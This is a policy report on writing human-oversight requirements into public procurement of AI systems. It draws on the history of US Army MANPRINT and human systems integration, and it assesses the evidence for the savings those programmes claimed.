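# Building human oversight requirements into the procurement of AI systems

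## How governments buy systems and what human oversight of AI means

Public procurement is how governments buy goods, services and software from outside suppliers. Agencies now buy artificial intelligence (AI) this way, including tools that compare faces at airports and tools that help assess benefit claims. Human oversight means that people supervise what such a system produces or does, and can correct it. Whether they can do so in practice depends partly on how the supplier designed the system. A government that does not build its own systems influences their design mainly through the requirements it sets when it buys. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, argue that buyers rarely turn the principle of oversight in ethical frameworks into an explicit requirement, so the supplier decides how people and the system will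 work together.

### The stages of a purchase

The main US procurement rulebook is the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Federal Procurement Process and Resources* (2023) sets out the basic sequence: an agency determines what it needs, publishes a solicitation, evaluates the offers, awards a contract and then administers it. Abbasi and colleagues, writing in Finland, describe much the same stages. The US government is rewriting the FAR. In June 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2026) announced the first of three releases of proposed rules. Agencies can already use rewritten text through authorised departures from the old rules, called deviations. For example, DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12* has required defence contracting officers to use the new text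 on commercial purchases since February 2026.

A purchase starts with a need. At this point the buyer can still change anything, including whether to automate the task at all, and changes take only staff time. In *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, OMB's director, Vought (2025), tells civilian agencies to bring together officials from different fields at this stage and make a first judgement on whether the system is likely to drive decisions with serious effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. The buyer should also settle which decisions must stay with a person and how many staff will be available to make them.

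The next step is market research, when the buyer looks at what suppliers offer and can still revise the stated need. Vought asks agencies to seek demonstrations, where feasible, in conditions close to real use. Some buyers go further and pay for trials. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, examined 13 federal AI purchases in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). One was Maven, a defence programme that uses AI to pick out potential targets in imagery for people to assess. Its officials reported awarding fairly small contracts to several vendors to test their products before committing to larger contracts.

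Early work of this kind takes time, which gives an official with a deadline a reason to cut it short. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that a contract under the FAR can take two years to award, and that at this pace agencies are no longer buying innovation.

The solicitation is the document in which the buyer states its requirements, invites bids and explains how it will choose between them. The buyer can still correct it after publication. The Interior Department's Interior Business Center, for example, announces clarifications and changes through amendments. An amendment causes some delay and gives bidders extra work, but the agency owes no supplier any money for it because nobody has a contract yet.

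In source selection, agency staff assess bids against the published criteria. A buyer that wants to reward a quality it did not ask for must generally amend the solicitation and take revised offers, but it can still reject the proposals it receives. Army officials told GAO that they had rejected proposals for AI targeting software that would have cost around $300,000 per vehicle per year on a new combat vehicle, and were looking for a cheaper licensing model. Rejecting proposals for the right reasons takes expertise. Officials on a Veterans Affairs claims project told GAO that they had struggled to write effective selection criteria because they did not have enough.

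The contract is awarded when the buyer signs it. The supplier then delivers the system, which must pass an acceptance test before the buyer accepts it. The rewritten rules for commercial purchases, in the Department of Energy's *Part 12* (2026), let the government inspect or test what the supplier delivers and require repair or replacement of anything that does not conform to the contract, at no increase in price. This remedy covers only what the contract requires. If the contract requires an override button and the button works, the supplier has met that requirement, even if the button does little to help the person who has to use it.

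Once the system is in use, the agency can change its own staffing, training and working rules at its own expense. Changing the system itself usually requires modifying the contract. The agency can also end the contract for its own convenience, but it must then pay for the share of the work already done, plus reasonable charges resulting from the termination, and find a replacement.

At renewal, the agency regains some of the bargaining power it had before award, because it can decline to extend the contract. This threat is weaker if moving its data and retraining its staff would be expensive. Renewal also allows new rules to be applied to old contracts. Vought applied the 2025 requirements to new solicitations and also to options to renew or extend that were exercised from about the end of September 2025. To make good use of renewal, the agency needs a record of how the system has performed.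 Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) noticed that a model for assessing disaster damage from aerial images had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling. GAO found that they had not documented this, and that FEMA had continued with the same vendor for another 12 months. FEMA has since retired the system.

### Why award matters

Suppliers competing for a contract have a reason to offer a better review screen or more complete records. That competition ends once the buyer awards the contract at an agreed price. If the buyer then discovers that its staff cannot see why the system flagged a case, the supplier can charge for the improvement as extra work.

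How the buyer gets such a change depends on the type of contract. Under the FAR's *52.243-1 Changes-Fixed-Price* (1987), a standard clause for fixed-price work, the contracting officer may order certain changes within the general scope of the contract, including changes to the specifications of goods that the supplier makes specially for the government. The supplier must continue with the work as changed, and the officer must adjust the price, the schedule or both if the change affects cost or time. Under the standard commercial terms, however, changing the contract's terms requires the written agreement of both parties, so a supplier can refuse.

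Two federal AI purchases show this effect. FEMA wanted a generative AI tool to help communities write plans for reducing disaster damage, and it used an existing contract because a new one would not have been ready by its deadlines. Officials told GAO that, as a result, they could not require the vendor to test the tool after award to improve its planning features. Maven's early contracts lacked well-defined requirements because the Defense Department wanted the capability quickly. Officials found that they could not hold vendors to weekly deliverables. To fix this, they are adding performance requirements before they award follow-on contracts.

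Defence buyers have long made the same argument about design. GAO's *The Army Can Better Integrate Manpower, Personnel, And Training* (1985) cites studies of weapon systems in which decisions made before the first milestone review (a formal decision on whether a programme may move to its next phase) committed the buyer to about 70 percent of life-cycle cost. The figure does not mean that 70 percent had already been spent. It also comes from hardware, where a late change may mean rebuilding equipment. Software is usually easier to alter, so it would be wrong to apply the figure to AI. With AI, the contract may well be a greater obstacle to late changes than the engineering.

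### What the buyer can influence

The buyer's influence also depends on what it is buying.

In custom development, the supplier builds the system to the agency's specification. Veterans Affairs, for example, awarded a contract to develop AI that would look for signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey responses. The buyer of a custom system can specify what the overseer (the person assigned to supervise the system) will see, when the system must wait for approval and what it must record, but the system costs more and takes longer to build.

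A configured commercial product already exists, so the buyer can usually choose settings, user permissions and workflow steps but will have difficulty getting the supplier to redesign it for one customer. Under the rewritten rules, federal agencies must buy a commercial product or service when one meets their needs. They must generally accept the software licences offered to the public, and they generally may not demand technical information that the supplier does not customarily give the public. Much therefore depends on how the agency describes its needs. If the stated needs include a review screen that shows the evidence behind each recommendation, a product without one does not meet them.

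With a subscription to a hosted model, the supplier runs the AI on its own computers or a cloud provider's, and the agency's staff use it over a network. The agency controls who may use the model, for which tasks and with what checks, but the supplier controls the model itself and may update it at any time unless the contract says otherwise. The agency may test one version before awarding the contract and find its staff using another six months later. Vought therefore encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before the supplier deploys it, or that the supplier return to the previous version if the new one fails them.

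Many purchases mix these types, as when a contractor builds a custom application on top of a hosted model. Agencies can also acquire AI without deciding to buy it. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, acquired software to track building maintenance. Officials told GAO that the vendor had added a chatbot that no requirement called for. An agency is unlikely to have required oversight of an AI feature it did not request.

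### Forms of human oversight

People can oversee an AI system before it acts, while it acts or afterwards.

With prior approval, nothing takes effect until a person confirms it. This is often what people mean by a human "in the loop". It can stop an error before it does harm, but it uses staff time on every case. Suppose an office receives 600 recommendations a day and a proper check takes five minutes. Checking them all takes 50 hours a day, which requires about seven full-time staff. If the office has assigned two people, they will approve most recommendations without a proper check.

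With supervision, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can stop it, correct it or take over (a human "on the loop"). This needs fewer people, but it works only if the person notices the problem in time. It offers little protection where the system acts within seconds and nobody can undo the result.

In a later audit, reviewers examine decisions that have already taken effect, often only a sample. They may find a pattern that no single case reveals, such as a higher error rate for one group of applicants. The audit helps the people already affected only if the agency can reverse its decisions. It also depends on records, which Abbasi and colleagues list as inputs, outputs, the reasons for decisions, the model version and each person's role.

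A buyer can combine these forms, but it needs to specify which ones it wants, because each places different requirements on the supplier. General policy language is too broad to settle this. According to the National Law Review's summary, a companion OMB memorandum on the use of AI calls for adequate human oversight through training and appropriate safeguards for human intervention, but the agency still has to decide who intervenes and when.

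### The four conditions for meaningful oversight

Oversight is meaningful when the people who supervise an AI system can notice its errors and correct them. For that they need:

- information: they can see the output, the facts behind it and any sign that the system is uncertain;
- time: they can examine a case properly before the decision takes effect or the harm occurs;
- skill: they understand the subject and know how this system tends to go wrong;
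- authority: they can reject an output or stop the system, and do not suffer for doing so.

Abbasi and colleagues propose similar procurement requirements, covering explanations, user competence, workload and rights of control. They drew these from earlier literature and have not yet tested them in real purchases. They warn that, without explicit requirements, a supplier may provide controls that are "technically present but practically unusable". Yet a supplier could easily meet their own sample clause for a case-handling system with such controls. The clause requires that a human operator can override every AI recommendation and that the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision.

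A hypothetical benefits office buys a fraud-detection system under that clause. The system recommends which payments to suspend, and every screen has an override button. The screen shows a risk score of 87 out of 100 but not the records it is based on. Each clerk must clear 120 cases in a seven-and-a-half-hour shift, which leaves under four minutes for a file that takes fifteen to read. The clerks had two hours of training on the menus, and nobody told them that the model often wrongly flags seasonal workers' irregular pay as hidden income. A clerk who overrides a recommendation needs a manager's signature, and the office counts overrides against the clerk's performance rating.

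This system would pass an acceptance test based on the clause, because pressing the button removes the suspension and the log records both decisions. Yet the clerks have none of the four conditions. The supplier designed the screen and could have written better training, but the office set the quota, the signature rule and the performance rating, and no contract term would have corrected those. A buyer therefore has to plan its own staffing and working rules alongside the requirements it places on the supplier. Even then, people tend to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, which researchers call automation bias, so the buyer needs to test whether its overseers catch errors.

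### Human systems integration as a precedent

Defence ministries have worked on a similar problem for decades. Human systems integration (HSI) is the practice of designing and buying a system together with the people who will operate, maintain and support it. The US Army's version, from the mid-1980s, was MANPRINT, short for Manpower and Personnel Integration. The Department of War's *Human Systems Integration* page, from what was until recently the Defense Department, gives seven domains:

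- manpower, or how many people the system needs;
- personnel, or what aptitudes and experience they must have;
- training;
- human factors engineering, which fits the design to human abilities and limits;
- safety and occupational health;
- force protection and survivability;
- habitability, meaning living and working conditions.

Lists vary a little. The Army definition that GAO reported in 1985 counts system safety and health hazards separately and omits survivability and habitability.

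HSI is the closest large precedent because it is a public buyer's attempt to make private suppliers design around the user, and Department policy is to begin HSI planning early in a programme. Three of the conditions for oversight also have matching HSI domains, though authority does not: human factors engineering affects what information the overseer sees, manpower affects how much time there is for each case, and personnel and training affect the overseer's skill.

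The comparison is imperfect in other ways too. A major weapon programme passes through several milestone reviews over many years, and reviewers can check at each one whether soldiers will be able to use the equipment. An agency that subscribes to a hosted model may have only one decision to make before award, and the model may change afterwards. HSI also seeks the best combined performance from people and equipment at the lowest cost of ownership, while an overseer must sometimes slow the system down or reject its output, which can look like worse performance at a higher cost. Finally, HSI plans for the people who operate a system, but the person with most to lose from a wrong benefits decision is the claimant, who does not operate it.

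## How defence made staffing, training and human factors part of acquisition

By the late 1970s the US armed services were buying weapons that could do their job on paper but that ordinary units struggled to operate and maintain. Rules on staffing, training and human factors already existed, and the reforms of the 1980s tried to make programme managers, the officials who run a purchase, follow such rules while the design could still change. Some of the new rules required a document and others an analysis, while a few set a level of performance that the system had to reach or gave someone the power to stop the programme. How hard a rule was to ignore depended largely on which of these it did.

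### What was going wrong

In August 1980 two retired generals, George Blanchard and Walter Kerwin, completed *Man/Machine Interface – A Growing Crisis*, a study for the Army Chief of Staff. As GAO later summarised it, they found that the Army needed better ways to estimate how many people a new system would require, and that its weapons developers needed better training in the subject. They also identified four faults in management and contracting that GAO found again in 1985. The Army had already started many improvements, but Blanchard and Kerwin called these "fragmented, based on reactions rather than vision".

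GAO's *Effectiveness of U.S. Forces Can Be Increased Through Improved Weapon System Design*, published in January 1981, covers all the military services. Its examples include a tank hatch too small for a soldier in winter clothing and a handheld missile that missed because it startled the person firing it. Poorly designed displays and controls on the P-3 and S-3 naval aircraft led to many of the operator errors discovered when the aircraft entered service.

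GAO concluded that human error might cause at least half of all major system failures. It took this figure from a Defense Department study and a contractor's study, and acknowledged that the services' own failure records could not support an accurate estimate. Staff usually recorded a failure as a hardware fault unless a person was clearly the cause.

The report has firmer evidence on standards and testing. Design standards covered body size and the physical layout of controls, but mostly left out skill levels, fatigue and how many trained people the services would have. Test organisations told GAO that they could often study human performance only if this did not interfere with other tests. In early trials, the contractor's technicians and engineers usually operated the equipment, and they were often more skilled than the soldiers who would receive it.

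GAO then tried to find out whether the Navy's planning for crews and training had influenced the design of two systems already in service, the SLQ-32 electronic warfare system and the Tomahawk cruise missile. According to GAO's *Comments on Navy's Manpower, Personnel, and Training Planning Process* (1983), it could not tell because the Navy had never produced some of the records and had destroyed others, and many of the original staff had moved on.

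GAO learned why the existing rules had so little effect. Since the early 1960s, programmes had been required to consider staffing and training at an early stage. By 1983 more than 80 Navy directives, instructions and notices governed the process, some out of date and some inconsistent with each other. An interim notice on starting programmes, issued that May, left out staffing and training. One official told GAO that instructions had existed for years and nobody was following them, and another called the subject "an inconvenience". GAO cautioned that its survey was limited and that these views might not be widespread.

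Another directive would not have removed managers' incentive to neglect staffing and training. An earlier Navy study had found that a programme is less likely to win approval as its expected costs rise, so a manager who uncovered a large future bill for crews and training was damaging their own programme.

When GAO turned to the Army in its 1985 report, it found that:

- no one was in charge of integrating manpower, personnel and training into weapon programmes;
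- the Army did not identify these needs early enough to influence system design;
- it did not clearly define them for the contractors designing and developing the systems;
- contracts did not include incentives for good planning of these needs.

GAO took its examples from 1984 Army reports. The Army had underestimated how many people it would need to maintain the Black Hawk helicopter and had to recruit more after the helicopter entered service. Managers of the helicopter's flight simulator had not accounted for changes to the helicopter's design, so only one simulator was available when a third of the helicopters had been built. The Army fielded the M1 tank before it had developed the maintenance training, so it was going to introduce that training without formally evaluating it. Nobody had analysed what skills the launcher crew needed for the Multiple Launch Rocket System. The Army therefore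 did not know what would happen if it assigned less skilled soldiers.

These cases are better evidence for GAO's argument for acting early than the figure of 70 percent of life-cycle cost, which GAO took from other studies and did not calculate for any of these systems.

The Army had prepared or sponsored more than 50 studies in four years, and three of its organisations were each writing their own plan for the whole Army. A regulation already made the Deputy Chief of Staff for Personnel responsible for checking staffing plans and human factors analyses before each milestone review. But the Deputy Chief's office had not explained how to do this, so each staff officer decided what to look at. The office had a standard format for the check, but staff had used it for only one of the five systems reviewed in fiscal year 1984. Staff officers did not automatically receive the human factors reports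 that could have identified a reason to hold a programme back.

### HARDMAN: estimating crews by comparison

GAO's 1981 report noted that the services had no agreed method for forecasting the skills of future personnel. The Navy had begun HARDMAN (from "hardware" and "manpower") in 1977 to work on a related problem, estimating how many people a new system would need.

A new system has no service record, so HARDMAN analysts estimate its workload from existing equipment. They divide the proposed system into functions, find equipment that already performs each one and use its known workload as a baseline. They adjust the baseline for differences in the new design and convert the workload into numbers of people, skills and training courses. They then compare the result with the people the service expects to have, and look for design changes that would close any gap.

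Suppose an existing radar needs 12 hours of maintenance for every 100 hours of operation, and its transmitter accounts for 8 of them. Engineers expect a new transmitter to need half as much work, which would reduce the total to 8 hours. If the service has 50 radars and runs each for 600 hours a month, it will need 2,400 hours of maintenance a month. If each technician can give 100 hours a month to the job, the service will need 24 technicians, compared with 36 for the old transmitter. The programme manager can then compare the price of the better transmitter with the lifetime cost of 12 technicians.

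HARDMAN analysis could show that one design needed fewer people, but it did not oblige anyone to choose that design, and GAO warned that it could not by itself overcome resistance to this kind of planning. The Navy planned to try it on six systems in fiscal year 1984. The Army adapted the method, applied it to five systems in the same year and planned to cover ten more over the next two years. No one could yet check the estimates, because the systems had to enter service before anyone could count the people they actually needed.

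The full method was also expensive and time-consuming, according to Brandenburg (2000) in the Army handbook *MANPRINT in Acquisition*, and it needed a mainframe computer. A narrower technique, Early Comparability Analysis, identifies the tasks on an existing system that demand the most in staffing, skills and training, so that designers can avoid repeating them. Both techniques depend on how closely the old system resembles the new one. An existing radar is a good baseline for its replacement, but a buyer automating a task for the first time may have no baseline.

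### MANPRINT: from a list of users to a scored bid

General Richard Thompson, head of the Army Materiel Command, coined the term MANPRINT in 1984, according to *An Annotated Bibliography of MANPRINT-Related Assessments and Evaluations*. By August 1985, the month before GAO's report on the Army, the Army had given the personnel chief authority to coordinate the programme and created a senior civilian post to lead it. It approved Army Regulation 602-2, which governs MANPRINT, on 21 July 1986. According to GAO's follow-up, the Army made MANPRINT a source selection criterion for all new systems solicited after 27 June 1986.

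The criterion responded directly to the finding about incentives, since a contractor that neglected the crew could now lose marks for it. But unless the solicitation also set a minimum, a bid with a poor crew station could still win on price or firepower.

Brandenburg's handbook gives the fullest account of the procedure as it stood in 2000. It is guidance, not official Army policy. By 2000 the Army had made some of the original steps optional, and programme managers could choose which activities their programme needed.

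The work began with the target audience description, which lists the military occupations that will operate, maintain, repair and support a system, and sources of information about the people in each. The Army knows a good deal about its enlisted soldiers because recruits take a standard aptitude test.

Brandenburg gives an example of how the Army could use this information to choose between designs. The cheapest design needs maintainers from an occupation that will stay short of people for six years. Another costs more but diagnoses its own faults. The Army chooses the more expensive design because it would not have the people to maintain the cheapest one. By 2000 the description was no longer mandatory, although Brandenburg still considered it essential to identify the users early.

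A joint working group wrote a second document, the System MANPRINT Management Plan, before the first milestone review, and the programme then kept it up to date. For each problem, the plan recorded the likely impact, the steps staff had taken, the solutions they had not tried and the agency responsible. The U.S. Army's *MANPRINT Management* notes that all systems once had to have a plan, but by the late 1990s one was only "highly desirable".

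The limits on the design came from the operational requirements document, in which the Army stated what the new system had to do. Neither of the other two documents set any. Brandenburg treats writing the requirements document as the most important step, because a requirement missing from it would probably never be met. A requirement could have both a threshold, which the user must have, and an objective, which the user would like. If the objective for operator training were three weeks and the threshold five, the programme could accept a design that took four weeks to learn but not one that took six. Where nobody had set a threshold, designers could assume there was no limit to what they could demand of people.

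A threshold was a required level of performance. It was the strongest tool MANPRINT staff had before a contract was signed, but it also took the most effort, because they had to justify the number. The most important thresholds went into the programme's formal baseline. If the system missed one of those, the official deciding on the programme would require a reassessment of the design or the alternatives.

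The next step was to get the requirements into the solicitation. Staff compared the approved requirements with the solicitation in a table called a crosswalk, which showed each requirement, the matching text in the solicitation, the reason for any difference and the effect on testing. If the solicitation did not accurately reflect the requirements, the organisation developing the system was supposed to correct it. The crosswalk only compared documents, but it was useful because it addressed GAO's complaint that contractors did not receive clear requirements, and it recorded who had dropped a requirement and why.

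The solicitation could also ask bidders how they would identify problems for users, involve specialists in the design and plan the training. It could require the winner to deliver particular documents. The Department of Defense's *HSI Body of Knowledge* (2022) lists standard descriptions for several of these documents, including a human engineering programme plan, a test plan and separate design documents for operators and maintainers. These documents could not replace a threshold, because a contractor could deliver them all on time and still produce a system that was hard to use.

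Finally, typical soldiers had to operate and maintain the system in field tests under realistic conditions. MANPRINT staff were supposed to check that the test troops matched the target audience, which addressed the problem of contractors' experts running the trials. Brandenburg describes this operational testing as the main way to confirm that a system met its MANPRINT thresholds.

Much of this was harder to apply to off-the-shelf products. Brandenburg warns that the Army may have very little influence over their design, and recommends making MANPRINT a major criterion in the solicitation and source selection. Staff also needed to raise concerns during market research, when the Army could still decide that no existing product was suitable.

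### The milestone review and the question of a veto

Before a milestone review, specialists could assess the programme in each MANPRINT domain. The personnel command, for example, covered manpower, personnel and training on major systems, and other offices covered safety, health hazards and survivability. The Army Research Laboratory combined their findings into a draft MANPRINT assessment and sent it to the programme manager and the users' representative, who could fix the problems or reply. The personnel chief's office then signed the final version and sent it to the officials conducting the review.

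For major systems, the Army Systems Acquisition Review Council, a group of top managers, recommended whether a programme should enter its next phase. The personnel chief or a representative sat on the council and so had a say in the recommendation, but the Secretary of the Army made the decision.

A MANPRINT officer first raised a problem with the working team and the programme manager. If they did not resolve it, it went into the assessment and, by the same route, to the council or whichever official was deciding on the programme. The handbook sorts problems by severity. A "concern" should be resolved if time and resources permit, and a "major issue" as soon as possible in the next phase. A "critical issue", such as one likely to kill a crew member or seriously degrade the mission, must be resolved before the programme can proceed.

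The rule on critical issues was close to a veto on paper, but it had two weaknesses. MANPRINT staff could classify a problem as critical, but only the official in charge of the milestone decision could hold the programme back. The Army also assessed programmes only "when needed/requested" and when it had the resources. If nobody asked for an assessment, a programme could reach its review without any critical issue on record.

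The handbook gives an example in a sample assessment, with the system's name removed. Temperatures inside a vehicle's workspace often reached 100 to 125 degrees Fahrenheit (38 to 52 degrees Celsius), and the assessors warned of heat stroke, coma and death. They suggested cooling the air or using the vehicle only in cool areas. The Army Materiel Command had instead accepted the risk, provided that users knew about it and took precautions such as relieving an overheated operator. The assessors pointed out that relieving an operator would require another trained operator, and they rated human factors amber.

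In the same assessment, certain high-risk safety hazards were handled more firmly, since the test command's approval to release the equipment depended on corrections being tested and proven. This is only one example, but it shows the difference between an office that can record an objection and one whose approval the programme needs.

Middlebrooks (2009), the second edition of an Army bibliography, lists 583 MANPRINT assessments and evaluations, and 443 reports by Army testers on related issues. Some of the work predates MANPRINT, and the totals do not show how often a finding changed a design. Brandenburg urged staff to record savings because the programme had to justify its budget.

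### The rules in force in 2026

The Army has revised Regulation 602-2 several times. The 1994 edition added soldier survivability as a domain, as Zigler notes in a review of its first 20 years. The 2015 edition, the U.S. Army's *Human Systems Integration in the System Acquisition Process*, replaced the name MANPRINT with Army HSI. The latest edition in the regulation's published history is dated 29 June 2022, and its stated purpose is to set policy, responsibilities and requirements for carrying out HSI. A general regulation can require Army organisations to plan and analyse, but each system's own requirements still have to set the performance level for that system. More than 200 practitioners work with Army programmes, according to the U.S. Army's *Experiencing HSI* (2023).

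Three documents apply across the services:

- Department of Defense Directive 5000.01 requires HSI planning to begin early in a programme. This is a duty to plan.
- Department of Defense Instruction 5000.95 defines HSI as the combined analysis, design and assessment of requirements, concepts and resources across the seven domains. This is mainly a matter of analysis.
- The *Human Systems Integration Guidebook* offers best practices for each domain. It is advice, and it replaced a chapter of an older acquisition guidebook.

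None of these provisions sets a minimum level of human performance, and none of them gives an HSI specialist a veto.

It is less certain whether these documents still apply after the acquisition reforms of 2025 and 2026. Rewriting the FAR does not by itself cancel them, because the FAR governs federal contracts while the 5000 series governs how the Department runs its programmes. However, in November 2025 the Department also announced an overhaul of its own acquisition system, intended to deliver weapons faster. Its HSI page, which uses the new name "Department of War", still cites the directive and the instruction as current policy and still offers the guidebook. That is reasonable evidence that the duty to plan remained after the change of name, but weaker evidence about late 2026, because the page is undated. A buyer that wants to rely on either document in a contract should check the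 current text.

The reforms may matter more for how often HSI can influence a design. The new rules favour commercial products, so more purchases are likely to be ones where, as Brandenburg warned, the buyer has least influence over the design. For those purchases, the buyer has to rely mainly on the written statement of need and the criteria for choosing a supplier to get HSI needs met.

The supply of trained staff is another limit. A working group that the Department set up in 2012 concluded that the Department needed standard practices, better tools and a proper career path for HSI specialists. Blanchard and Kerwin had asked for better methods and training in 1980.

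Britain's Ministry of Defence calls its version human factors integration. Its policy is in Joint Service Publication 912, and Defence Standard 00-251 sets out what suppliers should do. The policy applies to the ministry's own project teams, but the standard binds a supplier only if the contract includes it. Together they mainly require analyses and documents, such as an early analysis of human-related risks, a plan and a running log of issues. The required levels of performance have to be set in each contract's system requirements. The British list of domains also includes social and organisational factors, such as how teams are structured and share information, which the American list lacks. These factors help determine whether an operator is really free to challenge a system's recommendations.

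## Evidence that early attention to people paid off

MANPRINT staff had to justify their budget, so the Army and its contractors collected examples of what the work had achieved. The examples are good evidence that specialists improved particular designs, but weaker evidence that the work saved money, because most of the savings are forecasts by people with an interest in the result.

### Forecast savings on four Army systems

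Booher (1997), in *Human Factors Integration*, reviewed four systems for the Army Research Laboratory. He worked as an outside contractor, but he had published a book on MANPRINT in 1990. He gave savings for three of the systems:

| System | Forecast saving | Cost | Ratio | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | $3.29 billion | $74.9 million | 44 to 1 | 20 years |
| Apache Longbow helicopter | $268.8 million | $12.3 million | 22 to 1 | 20 years |
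| Fox reconnaissance vehicle | $2–4 million | $60,000 | 33 to 1 or more | 1 year |

The Army applied MANPRINT to the Comanche, a new armed reconnaissance helicopter, from the beginning. The manufacturer, Boeing-Sikorsky, attributed 500 design improvements to MANPRINT. For example, reporting a target took five steps, compared with 34 on an existing helicopter, and a guard around the tail rotor protected people on the ground.

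MANPRINT analysis also settled the size of the crew. The Army had hoped to manage with one pilot. Analysts modelled the planned missions and counted the points at which the crew would have too much to do. Without automation, a single pilot would be overloaded at 263 points and a crew of two at 43. With automation, those counts fell to ten and zero. The Army chose two seats, even though the extra cockpit equipment would need 12 percent more maintenance support.

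Minninger, Skonieczny and Yawn, of the Analytic Sciences Corporation, produced the Comanche forecast in 1995. They used records that Boeing-Sikorsky and the Army's programme office had kept for five years, and compared Comanche with the Kiowa and Cobra helicopters it would replace. They calculated that the Army would avoid $2.67 billion in manpower costs, $440 million in personnel and training costs, and $180 million in costs related to safety, health and survivability.

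This is an estimate of what the Army would save by replacing old helicopters with a new one. To measure what MANPRINT contributed, the analysts would have had to estimate the costs of a Comanche designed without it. Booher acknowledges that they could not always identify which savings came directly from human factors work, because that work was so closely linked to work on reliability and logistics.

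The manpower saving also relies on a target. The analysts took maintenance hours for the old helicopters from an Army regulation, but for Comanche they used the Army's requirements for the aircraft. GAO's *Comanche Helicopter* (1992) had already warned that Comanche might need more than the Army's goal of 2.6 hours of maintenance for each hour of flight. If so, the Army would have to add maintenance staff or fly less. The analysts also assumed that Comanche would fly no more than the old helicopters, although the Army expected units to use it more heavily.

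The same analysts forecast that Comanche would avoid 91 deaths and 116 disabling injuries over 20 years. They began with nine years of accident records, in which they found 65 deaths that better design could have prevented. Extending that rate to 20 years would give about 144 deaths, so they must have adjusted the figure, but Booher does not explain how. He lists design improvements that would prevent such accidents, including a stronger airframe, a warning system for low flight and an engine that could run for 20 minutes after losing its oil. Designers of a new helicopter might well have included some of these without MANPRINT.

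The ratio of savings to cost also depends on which costs are counted. Booher calculated 122 to 1 from planned MANPRINT spending of about $27 million over the next ten years, and 44 to 1 after adding what the Army had spent at the design stage. The National Research Council's *Human-System Integration in the System Development Process* (2007) called Comanche an outstanding success and repeated the claim of savings worth 40 times the investment. It referred readers to a review by Booher and Minninger, so its figure does not independently confirm the original estimate. The Army cancelled Comanche in 2004, and the predicted savings and avoided deaths never happened. According to the 2007 report, the official explanation for the cancellation was software integration, not human factors.

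The Apache Longbow was an upgrade of a helicopter already in service. Its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, estimated the savings itself in 1994. The MANPRINT team had recorded 161 problems that designers had not readily fixed, and had resolved 86 of them by the time of the study. The company judged 80 of those 86 suitable for costing, costed five, and estimated the total saving at $16.8 million.

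One of the five concerned seats that collapse in a crash to absorb the shock. New brackets got in their way, and correcting this cost less than $10,000. Another was a new panel that could have directed loose objects into an engine during flight, and removing that hazard accounts for more than $10 million of the total. Both defects were real, but the value of fixing them depends on how many accidents they would have caused. The company also added a work platform so that mechanics would stop standing on fragile parts. It estimated a saving of $4.6 million by assuming that mechanics would otherwise break an expensive part on 2 percent of about 92,000 visits. At 1 percent, the saving would be half as large.

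The five changes alone would return about five times what the company spent on them and on its whole MANPRINT team. Booher reached 22 to 1 by multiplying the savings and design costs by 16, which assumes that all 80 problems were worth as much on average as these five. But he calls the five "high payoff" examples, so the other 75 were probably worth less.

The Fox was a vehicle for detecting nuclear, biological and chemical contamination. The Army wanted to cut its crew from four to three while giving them more to do, and officials expected automation to keep the workload acceptable. The modified vehicle failed its operational test, and the programme was nearly cancelled. Specialists at the Army Research Laboratory then used computer models of the human body to combine two workstations into one. A model of the crew's tasks predicted that the new layout would shorten a mission by 22 minutes,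 or 12 percent.

The Fox analysis took four months. Its saving is the most believable of the three, because it consisted mainly of testing costs that the programme manager would otherwise have had to pay within about a year. But the attention to people came late, after a test had exposed the problem. The case shows that late work can sometimes rescue a design, and that it is risky to cut staff on the assumption that automation will replace them.

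The fourth system, Crusader, was a planned howitzer with a separate resupply vehicle. Researchers modelled different crew sizes in several climates and types of battle. On average, crews of two took 6 percent longer than crews of three and made 80 percent more errors. If the crew had to load the resupply vehicle by hand, even four people could not meet the required times. The researchers recommended crews of three for both vehicles and concluded that automatic loading was essential. The Army could use these findings before it built anything, but Booher gives no savings for them. The Defense Department cancelled Crusader in 2002.

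### Comparing programmes by the words in their documents

In *Human Systems Engineering and Program Success*, Algarín (2016) examined 16 major defence programmes to find out whether those that gave more attention to people did better. The programmes included the F-35 fighter, the Littoral Combat Ship and an Army communications network. The Army's HSI office was the main supporter of the research.

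Algarín collected 546 programme documents and calculated what percentage of the words in each related to HSI. She divided these words into three groups:

- manpower, personnel and training, including "staff", "training", "maintenance", "management" and "operational";
- human factors, habitability and survivability, including "workload", "usability", "people" and "performance";
- environment, safety and health, including "safety", "protect" and "security".

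Algarín then ran six logistic regressions, which estimate how the odds of a yes-or-no outcome change with other measurements. Three of the outcomes were official reports that a programme had breached its limits on cost, schedule or performance. Two came from GAO's assessments of cost growth, and the last was whether a programme had spent more in a year than it had requested. Because the study was exploratory, she used a significance threshold of 0.10, which is looser than the usual 0.05.

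| Outcome | Nagelkerke R squared | Significant word groups, with odds ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Cost breach | 0.03 | Model not significant |
| Performance breach | 0.07 | Model not significant |
| Schedule breach | 0.06 | Manpower, personnel and training: 0.48 |
| Total cost over budget | 0.13 | Manpower, personnel and training: 0.38 |
| Unit cost increase | 0.12 | Manpower, personnel and training: 0.35 |
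| Spending above request | 0.14 | Human factors group: 0.01; manpower, personnel and training: 2.87; environment, safety and health: 187.23 |

An odds ratio below 1 means that the problem was less likely where the words were more common. For schedule breaches, each extra percentage point of words about manpower, personnel and training was associated with about half the odds. According to Algarín's equation, the chance of a schedule breach is about 34 percent if these words make up 1 percent of the document, and about 19 percent if they make up 2 percent.

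However, spending above the request was more likely where documents used more words about manpower, personnel and training, or about environment, safety and health. These unfavourable results are weak. At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, only three of the six associations in the table would remain, all favourable to HSI.

Nagelkerke R squared is a rough measure, from 0 to 1, of how much of the variation in the outcome a model explains. The four significant models have values between 0.06 and 0.14, and Algarín acknowledges that they have little predictive power. The schedule model identified only 5 of the 146 documents linked to a breach and wrongly flagged 6 others, so predicting "no breach" every time would have been right slightly more often.

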